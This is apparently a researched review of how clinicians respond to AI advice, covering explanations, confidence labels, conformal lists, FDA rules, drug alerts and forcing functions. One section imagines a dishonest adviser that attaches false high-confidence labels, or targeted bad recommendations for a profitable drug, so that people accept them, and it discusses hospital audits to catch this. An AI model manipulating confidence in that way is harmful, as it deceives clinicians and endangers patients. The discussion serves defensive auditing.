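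The study's abstract, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and listed by Stanford University, says more cautiously that presenting the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". This is plausible because a physician with no diagnosis in mind has less to compare the explanation with. Testing it would require a larger experiment in which physicians have more correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change.

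### Explanations from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help when an AI is systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure (an inability to get enough oxygen) and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

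In *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician saw two cases without AI, to measure their starting accuracy, and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations along with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Because both groups saw both models, comparing the groups isolates the effect of the explanations better than comparing different AI systems would.

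According to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Healthcare Dive reports that adding explanations to the predictions improved accuracy slightly with the standard model but did not significantly help with the biased one.

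The non-significant result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it does show that explanations failed to recover most of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, in the situation where they were most needed. The task was also much closer to the participants' usual work than it was for Xu's physicians, because hospital ward staff often see respiratory failure. A floor effect can't explain the result, since the participants' accuracy was high enough to fall by 11 points.

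An image-based explanation highlights the part of a picture that influenced the model, but doesn't show what the model concluded from that part or why this favours one disease over another. A highlighted patch of lung on a chest X-ray could support a diagnosis of pneumonia or heart failure. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians need better tools for understanding why a model makes a specific decision.

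### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A written explanation might meet that need. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses as free text.

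The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short comment on each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list. Neither of those groups was significantly more accurate than the radiologists without AI.

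However, the three formats did not contain the same diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. The table's last two columns give ranges because the results varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
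|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

With 20 cases, 80% means 16 right diagnoses and 75% means 15. One extra right diagnosis from the AI could raise the radiologists' average accuracy by at most five points, and probably by less because they would sometimes have got that case right anyway. The AI's better answers could therefore account for at most part of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer. The list put the right diagnosis first in three fewer cases, which could account for its whole disadvantage.

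Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better than the other formats. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the short answer and 78% without AI. This second check excluded the cases where the formats differed most, and scores with AI were already high, so it could have missed a real effect. Still, the advantage of showing the reasoning remains uncertain. After adjustment for the radiologists' characteristics, step-by-step reasoning was better than the short answer only at the 10% significance level.

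### Did the reasoning help radiologists spot errors?

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they came as a short answer. Radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept a right diagnosis when it came with reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped because it allowed radiologists to judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this.

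They followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91% of the time when it didn't. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should also have been less willing to accept a diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty. The explanation's accuracy seems to have had little influence on them, perhaps because they recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and didn't need the explanation.

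These rates measure how often radiologists agreed with the AI, not how often they changed their diagnosis to match it, so they include radiologists who reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. The rates for wrong step-by-step diagnoses also come from only four cases.

The list did worst when the advice was wrong. Radiologists gave its incorrect first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking about diseases it leaves out. In one case, a woman had a tumour in her eye and growths in her liver and spine. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma, while the step-by-step version correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye. If the list's other errors were also this close to the truth, they may have been harder to spot. Even so, the result resembles the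 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which poor lists drew physicians towards treatments they would otherwise almost never have chosen.

### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to look different in the two cases. In odds form,

odds that the advice is right, given the explanation = odds that it is right × P(explanation | right) ÷ P(explanation | wrong).

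An AI that is right 80% of the time gives, on average, 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones in every 100. If 90% of each group comes with a convincing explanation, that makes 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Answers with a convincing explanation are then still right 80% of the time, so the explanation should not change anybody's mind. If only 45% of the wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, there are 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones with one, and those answers are right 89% of the time. An unconvincing explanation would then be a useful warning, because it would appear with 8 right answers and 11 wrong ones.

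The written explanations in Xu's experiment were probably closer to the first situation, because GPT-4V was told to justify whatever diagnosis it received, but lay people treated them as if they were in the second. The similar photographs had the same flaw, since all three showed the condition that the AI had predicted. Xu and colleagues suggest this display for lay people because it encourages them to compare images, but people who saw it lost slightly more from wrong advice than people who saw only the prediction. Adding photographs of the main alternative diagnosis would let people compare the two conditions.

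Even a one-sided explanation can help if it points to facts the clinician can check. A radiologist told that the liver contains several masses can look at the scan and ask what else would cause them. To catch an error this way, the clinician has to know which facts would distinguish the right diagnosis from the wrong one. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. This description fits Spitzer's radiologists better than Xu's physicians, whose first diagnosis was usually wrong.

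The differences between the three experiments fit this account, though other explanations are possible. Lay people could not judge what the signs meant. Jabbour's clinicians had relevant expertise, but the highlighted images they saw contained no argument to test. Spitzer's radiologists had both the expertise and an argument, and gained the most. But their AI was right more often than wrong in every format, while half of the AI predictions that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from a biased model. An experiment that showed the same radiologists the same right and wrong diagnoses, with and without reasons, would distinguish between these explanations.

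Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations make clinicians trust AI more. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found 33 studies that measured trust, and explanations increased it in 24. Only six studies measured safety. Explanations improved it in two, worsened it in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI more and were more confident in their own diagnoses when it provided explanations. However, the explanations that raise trust most may simply be the most persuasive ones.

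### The American rule on independent review

American law gives explanations a formal role in safety. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed by Congress in 2016, exempts some clinical decision support software if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
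2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

The FDA explained the fourth condition in its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The software or its labelling should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed on and how well it did in clinical tests. The software should also show the clinician which patient information it used and point out anything missing or unusual. The FDA also warned that people are more prone to automation bias when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when they have little time to decide.

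The FDA issued a revised version in January 2026 that is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement for independent review remains because it is in the law, which the FDA can't change.

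The AI systems in the three experiments all analysed images, so none would qualify for the exemption. The experiments therefore test the idea behind the rule, not the products it exempts. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is closer to a test of those products, because the cases and ChatGPT's advice were both text. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in that trial too, even though they had been trained in AI.

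Xu's results for lay people support limiting the exemption to software for professionals, but they give less support to the idea that professionals are safe from wrong advice once they can review the reasons. A clinician may not read the explanation, may read it without noticing the error, or may notice an error in the reasoning and accept the answer anyway. In Jabbour's study, clinicians lost accuracy even though they could see the explanations. In Spitzer's, radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they could read the reasoning.

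The older guidance's preference for lists also looks doubtful. Lists led to the most undue influence in Spitzer's experiment and in the sepsis experiment, although other differences between the formats may have contributed both times. These results give the FDA some grounds for accepting single recommendations, but they don't show that single recommendations are safe without review.

However, the FDA asks for a broader basis for recommendations than the explanations in these experiments. Learning that a tool performed poorly on patients over 80, or that it is missing today's blood test, gives a clinician a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, which a paragraph supporting the diagnosis does not. This kind of information might work better, but none of the three experiments tested it.

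The FDA could also ask for evidence that clinicians' review works. A company could give clinicians a set of cases in which some recommendations are wrong, and measure how many wrong recommendations they reject and how many right ones they accept, with and without the stated basis. This would cost more than checking that the information is on the screen, but it would also reveal software whose explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, which nobody can detect by reading the explanations one at a time.

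## Showing how confident the AI is

An interface can give clinicians a reason to doubt a particular recommendation by showing how likely it is to be wrong. Many AI systems calculate a probability for each answer, which the interface can show as a number, a word such as "probable", a colour, or a list of diagnoses that gets longer when the system is less sure. In theory this should help clinicians follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, rather than make them more or less willing to follow all advice.

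### What accurate labels are worth

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system attaches "90%" to 200 diagnoses and about 180 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. But good calibration is not enough to make a display useful. A system that is right in 75% of cases could attach "75%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but clinicians would learn nothing about which answers to doubt.

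Suppose instead that an AI marks half of its answers "high" and half "low", and is right in 95% of the "high" cases and 55% of the "low" ones. The AI and the clinician are then each right in 75% of cases overall. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two make errors independently within each group, the clinician is right in half of their disagreements, so without labels the clinician can't tell who is more likely to be wrong. With labels, the clinician is right in 14% of the disagreements marked "high" and 71% of those marked "low". The sensible policy is to follow the AI in "high" cases and mostly trust one's own judgment in "low" ones. The table shows how accurate that policy is with true and false labels.

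| Situation | Accuracy in "high" cases (follows the AI) | Accuracy in "low" cases (keeps own answer) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are true | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Labels carry no information | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Labels are reversed | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Labels are true, but "low" cases are harder for the clinician too | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

Surprisingly few false labels can remove the benefit. In 200 cases, 100 with each label, someone could mark 20 of the AI's wrong answers "high" and 20 of its right answers "low". The AI would then be right in 75% of both groups, making the labels worthless, but its overall accuracy and the number of "high" labels would not have changed.

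The last row of the table is based on a clinician who is still right 75% of the time overall, but is right in 90% of the "high" cases and 60% of the "low" ones. This is probably closer to real practice. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, which tested an AI for planning brain tumour surgery, found that the cases where the AI was wrong and least confident were similarly difficult for the human expert. Clinicians who respond to a "low" label by relying on their own judgement would then do so in the cases where they are weakest. Asking a colleague or ordering another test might be a better response.

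### An experiment with true labels

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested labels much like these in a non-clinical task. The 131 participants, all Australian undergraduates, chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

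About half of the participants saw a confidence label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" recommendations were right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60%, and the researchers told participants these rates beforehand. After each mission, all participants learned whether the aid had been right. Few clinicians get such reliable labels or such quick feedback.

The labels made no significant difference to any overall result, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates and the share of advice that was right.

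| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Missions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| With labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 88% |

Participants accepted advice labelled "highly confident" more readily and about 1.7 seconds faster, whether it was right or wrong. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong under one label than under the other.

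The labels may also have had little room to improve participants' decisions. In practice missions without the aid, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so they could check most recommendations for themselves. Accepting every "highly confident" recommendation would have raised their accuracy in those missions only from 88% to 90%. Labels could help a clinician more when there is no good way to check the advice.

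Each participant also completed half of the missions with a fuller display of the aid's reasoning, which showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had left out the rain, for example, its graph had no rain symbol. With this display, participants chose the right vehicle about four percentage points more often and took about a second less. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting right advice more often (91%, up from 86%). They rejected wrong advice 73% of the time, compared with 72% without the display, although the errors were visible on the screen. Spitzer's radiologists responded similarly to step-by-step reasoning.

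Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to examine the reasoning more closely, and so make the two displays work better together, but they found no sign of this.

An older experiment with pilots had a better result. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid was right in only 25% of its low-confidence cases, so rejecting all such advice worked well, and some pilots said they did this. If an AI's low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, the same strategy would mean rejecting mostly correct advice. Other studies found that graded alarms helped people who were busy with a second task, which is closer to working on a hospital ward.

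### Certainty scores for heart attacks

Few medical studies have tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI is. Jackson and colleagues found only two among the 45 studies they reviewed. In one, on chest X-rays, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

The other study, *SPICED-ACS*, is a 2019 online survey by Knoery, Bond and colleagues. They asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff to read 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and decide whether each showed a STEMI, a heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most of the tracings came with an invented score for how certain the computer was of a STEMI. Clinicians were right about 79% of the time with no score, 81% with a low score (0–20%), 75% with a medium one (30–60%) and 65% with a high one (80–100%). Only the drop with a high score was clearly significant.

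In the survey's own counts, clinicians correctly judged 73.7% of the tracings with a score and 79.0% of those without one. Yet the survey's abstract reports that having a score improved accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this.

The survey by Knoery and colleagues is at most a hint that false certainty does harm. They suggest that a high score encouraged automation bias, while a low one made clinicians look harder, but there are simpler explanations. Two-thirds of the tracings showed no STEMI, so a low score would often have pointed to the right answer and a high one to the wrong answer. Judging by the counts, each tracing also seems to have carried the same score for every participant. If so, the nine tracings with high scores may just have been harder to read. Clinicians also did about as well with misleading scores as with correct ones, which is odd if the scores influenced their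 readings.

### Words and colours

Many ECG machines already attach words such as "possible", "probable" and "consider" to their diagnoses. In 2019, Knoery and colleagues wrote that the effect of these words on clinicians was unknown. Words are quick to read, but one doctor may take "probable" to mean 60% and another 90%. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching participants what each label meant, and a hospital could do the same.

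Colours need the same kind of key, and they can stand for things other than confidence. For example, the green, yellow and red alerts of an AI checker used in Kenyan clinics show how serious a problem is, not how confident the AI is.

Language models can generate their own hedges, which adds another source of error. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested several models, some now outdated, on questions that patients might ask about their scan reports. The models explained medical terms correctly 98% of the time. But their odds of failing were about five times as high on questions about diagnostic confidence as on questions about anatomy. *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* found that people's main mistake was accepting plausible but flawed answers, especially on points that affected safety. It proposed adding uncertainty tags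 to the answers but did not test them.

### Lists that grow when the AI is unsure

Instead of one diagnosis and a percentage, an interface can show a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual method is conformal prediction. In its common form, it works as follows:

1. Developers run the AI on calibration cases, which have known diagnoses and played no part in its training.
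2. For each case, they score how badly the true diagnosis fitted the AI's prediction.
3. They find the cutoff that about 90% of these scores stay within.
4. For a new patient, the interface lists every diagnosis whose score is within the cutoff.

The AI might list one diagnosis for a clear case and six for a confusing one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that doctors can choose the confidence level, but that a higher level means longer lists.

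The 90% is an average over all patients who resemble the calibration cases. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, the lists could meet the 90% target while containing the right diagnosis for only half of those patients and 94% of the others. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so a hospital with few cases could end up with lists that fall short of 90%. With 19 calibration cases, the standard formula gives about one chance in twelve that the lists will contain the right diagnosis for fewer than 80% of future patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual way of stating the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases.

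It is also unclear how clinicians should use a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory does not define the best way to use one. A list shows which diagnoses remain plausible but not which is most likely. A doctor whose own diagnosis is not on the list might be wrong, or might have noticed an examination finding that the AI never received.

Two studies of eye specialists suggest that showing several possibilities can help or harm, though neither used lists with a coverage guarantee. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), ophthalmologists recorded their diagnoses and plans, read the structured output of AMIE, a medical AI based on Google's Gemini, and then revised their answers. The answers improved even in cases where AMIE's first choice was no better than the doctor's, which suggests that doctors used the output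 to reorder their own lists instead of just accepting it. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists were right 81% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's diagnosis, a difference of borderline significance. The researchers had chosen cases so that 60% of the AI's outputs were either wrong or gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis, so the drop combines the effects of error and ambiguity.

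### Clinicians can become surer without being right

Displaying the AI's confidence assumes that clinicians can compare it with an accurate sense of their own confidence, which AI advice may distort. Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning*, studied clinicians working on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, reports that the clinicians felt more confident and found the work easier with the AI, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, and overall became a worse guide to whether they were right. The AI gave no significant benefit in the hardest cases, where the most common failure was accepting a wrong suggestion.

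Smaller studies found something similar. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners' correct diagnoses of skin problems fell by 24 points when a fictitious AI gave them wrong advice, while their confidence rose by 5.7. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 clinicians judging possible autism were highly confident whether their AI was right or wrong. The trainees among them misjudged every case in which the AI was wrong, though that was only a handful of decisions.

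In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists changed their rating of a mammogram in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Nobody reread the images without AI, so some of the increase may have come from taking a second look. Still, the results show that counting only changed ratings can miss part of the AI's influence. A doctor who keeps the same diagnosis but feels surer of it may cancel a test that would have revealed a mistake.

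Collaboration between radiologists and AI can make confidence a better guide to accuracy. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) measured this as the gap in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, where a wider gap is better. The gap averaged 16 percentage points without support and 33 with it, across 11 radiologists supported by an AI and the AI supported by a radiologist.

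### Combining the two confidences

An interface could use the clinician's confidence to decide whether to show the AI's answer. Jackson and colleagues trace a version of this idea to Tschandl and colleagues, who studied displays of an AI's probabilities in skin cancer diagnosis in 2020 and concluded that experts who are highly confident in their first diagnosis should ignore the AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a design by Pranav Rajpurkar that uses both the clinician's confidence and the AI's, based on a randomised study of 227 radiologists. Errors fell by ten percentage points in cases where the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident. Given what Ong and colleagues found, such a system should ask clinicians how confident they are before showing them any advice. It would still not help clinicians who are confident but wrong.

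Software can also combine the two mathematically. For junior doctors checking ultrasound scans for a missing part of the fetal brain, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used

final score = 0.7 × the AI's probability + 0.3 × the clinician's confidence,

and for senior doctors it gave each half of the weight. The combination with senior doctors was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for those doctors alone. A formula can't be swayed by fluent wording, but it takes the AI's figure at face value. If the software reports an abnormality whenever the score exceeds 0.5, an AI that puts the probability at 100% will overrule any junior doctor.

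### Who checks the confidence figure?

Even an accurate confidence figure reflects only the information the system has. An AI that never received this morning's blood test may be 95% confident in a diagnosis that the test rules out. Greengrass argues that a confidence display that doesn't indicate missing data may reassure clinicians without making their confidence more accurate. Low confidence also doesn't show whether the system is suitable for the case. Greengrass proposes displaying a description of the missing information next to the confidence figure.

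A more basic problem is that a confidence figure supplied by the adviser is itself advice, so the adviser can use it to manipulate people. In the vehicle experiment, participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". A dishonest adviser could therefore put "highly confident" on the answers it wanted people to accept. A clinician could not recognise the false label from a single case, because even honest "90%" answers are wrong one time in ten.

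A stated confidence level therefore protects clinicians only if someone other than the adviser checks it against outcomes. A hospital could store each recommendation with its stated confidence, wait for the biopsy or final diagnosis, and see how often the recommendations at each confidence level were right. It could then replace the vendor's figure with its own, such as "answers marked high confidence were right 88% of the time here last year". Treatment recommendations are harder to check because the hospital never learns how the patient would have done on a different drug.

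An overall check can also miss manipulation that is rare and targeted. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of its "high" cases, and a manipulator replaces 10 in every 1,000 of them with bad recommendations for one profitable drug. Accuracy in "high" cases would fall to about 94%, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. The bad recommendations would be much easier to find if the auditor checked each drug separately.

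A list of possible answers would still pass a test of its 90% guarantee if a sponsor's product were added, because adding an option can never make the list less likely to contain the right answer. Practice Fusion's opioid menu worked in much the same way. To detect such additions, an auditor would have to count how often each option appears and how often it is right.

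## Making advice harder to accept or harder to ignore

Clinicians can ignore a confidence label without any effort. Other interfaces add friction, an extra step that takes time or effort, and the effect depends on whether that step makes advice harder to ignore or harder to accept. A hard stop blocks an order until the user complies or obtains an exemption, which makes advice harder to ignore and increases its influence. A forcing function, such as having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice, makes it harder to accept advice without thought, so it should reduce undue influence. The two are easy to confuse because both slow the clinician down for the sake of safety.

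### A block on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Patients who take it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept prescribing the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, first published in 2010, of an on-screen alert that blocked the order.

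The trial began in August 2006 with 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training. The researchers randomly assigned 985 to the alert and left 986 with the phone calls. The alert stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could order warfarin only if they stopped the antibiotic. They could order the antibiotic by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that it was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the on-screen exemption only seven times.

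The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the control group would have seen one. Clinicians who saw the alert therefore reordered about half as often (43% against 86.5%). Strom and Schinnar report that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, which is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

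The alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The university's ethics board judged these delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the delays harmed none of the four patients.

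The delays lasted up to three days, much longer than a phone call takes, so some clinicians may have given up on the order or forgotten to return to it. The case of the patient who missed preventive treatment particularly supports this explanation, because the on-screen exemption may well have covered that use.

It is unclear whether the board was right to stop the trial. If the alert group had behaved like the control group, it would have dropped about 26 of its 194 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore changed about 85 orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 changed orders. Whether the benefit outweighed these delays depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which the trial did not measure. Alerts often repeated for the same patient and involved only 52 patients, so about one patient in 13 had a delay. The trial also counted every dropped order as a success,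 even if the patient needed the drug.

Few studies look for harm of this kind. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the warfarin trial, it mentions an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the alert was introduced.

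### How much force the alert carries

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines software with three levels of friction at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, the software checked about 2.6 million prescriptions against fixed rules and flagged 123,914.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
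|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Friction may not explain all of these large differences. The hospital did not assign the levels at random and may have reserved the mandatory blocks for the clearest errors. The type of error also mattered. Doctors withdrew 68% of prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose or frequency, but only 2% of those flagged for treating a condition the drug was not meant for. Tang and colleagues also judged prescriptions by the software's own rules, so their figures measure how often doctors complied, not how often the software was right.

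The people who write a dosage rule can change many prescriptions quickly. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists revised the rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May, and doctors withdrew 85% of those flagged over the year. This is good if the new rule was right, but a mistaken rule, or one that a drug company had paid for, could have changed thousands of prescriptions just as quickly. Practice Fusion's opioid alert lacked this power because doctors could choose any entry in its menu.

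### Why clinicians override most alerts

Hospitals cannot simply block every order that might be wrong, because clinicians already see too many alerts. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe how alert fatigue occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to ignore or dismiss alerts, whether or not those alerts matter for the patient.

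Most medication alerts don't change what the clinician orders. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

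Clinicians can have good reasons to override alerts, so a high override rate does not show that they are careless. In Alabama, 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the allergy was recorded, so the clinician often had good evidence that it was safe. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

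Alert fatigue is therefore hard to tell from good judgment. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, and point out that a clinician with alert fatigue would override different types of alert at similar rates. The Alabama figures fit this pattern: clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. But clinicians who correctly judged nearly all the alerts irrelevant would produce the same figures.

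More specific alerts can get a better response. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% when the patient had a previous record of such painkillers and about 4% otherwise, so they seem to have considered the patient's history.

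Fatigue may also explain why the warfarin alert lost some of its effect. The 55 clinicians who triggered it saw it fewer than four times each on average, so this alert alone cannot have tired them, but they may have been tired of other alerts. Another possible explanation is that they learned to phone the pharmacy.

Clinicians who habitually override alerts get some protection from bad advice, but they also miss nearly all the good advice. A hard stop removes that protection, so its advice has to be right much more often than advice in an ordinary alert.

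### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential experiment on forcing functions for AI advice. The 199 participants were American adults doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, not clinicians. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right for 75% of the meals. For the other 25%, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

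Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The table shows how they did at finding the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
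|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions, which made people answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it, cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no AI. When the whole decision was counted, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

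Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also benefited less from correct advice. The published averages imply that they found the main source of carbohydrate in about 72% of meals when they saw correct advice immediately, and about 67% with a forcing function. At those rates, forcing functions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time.

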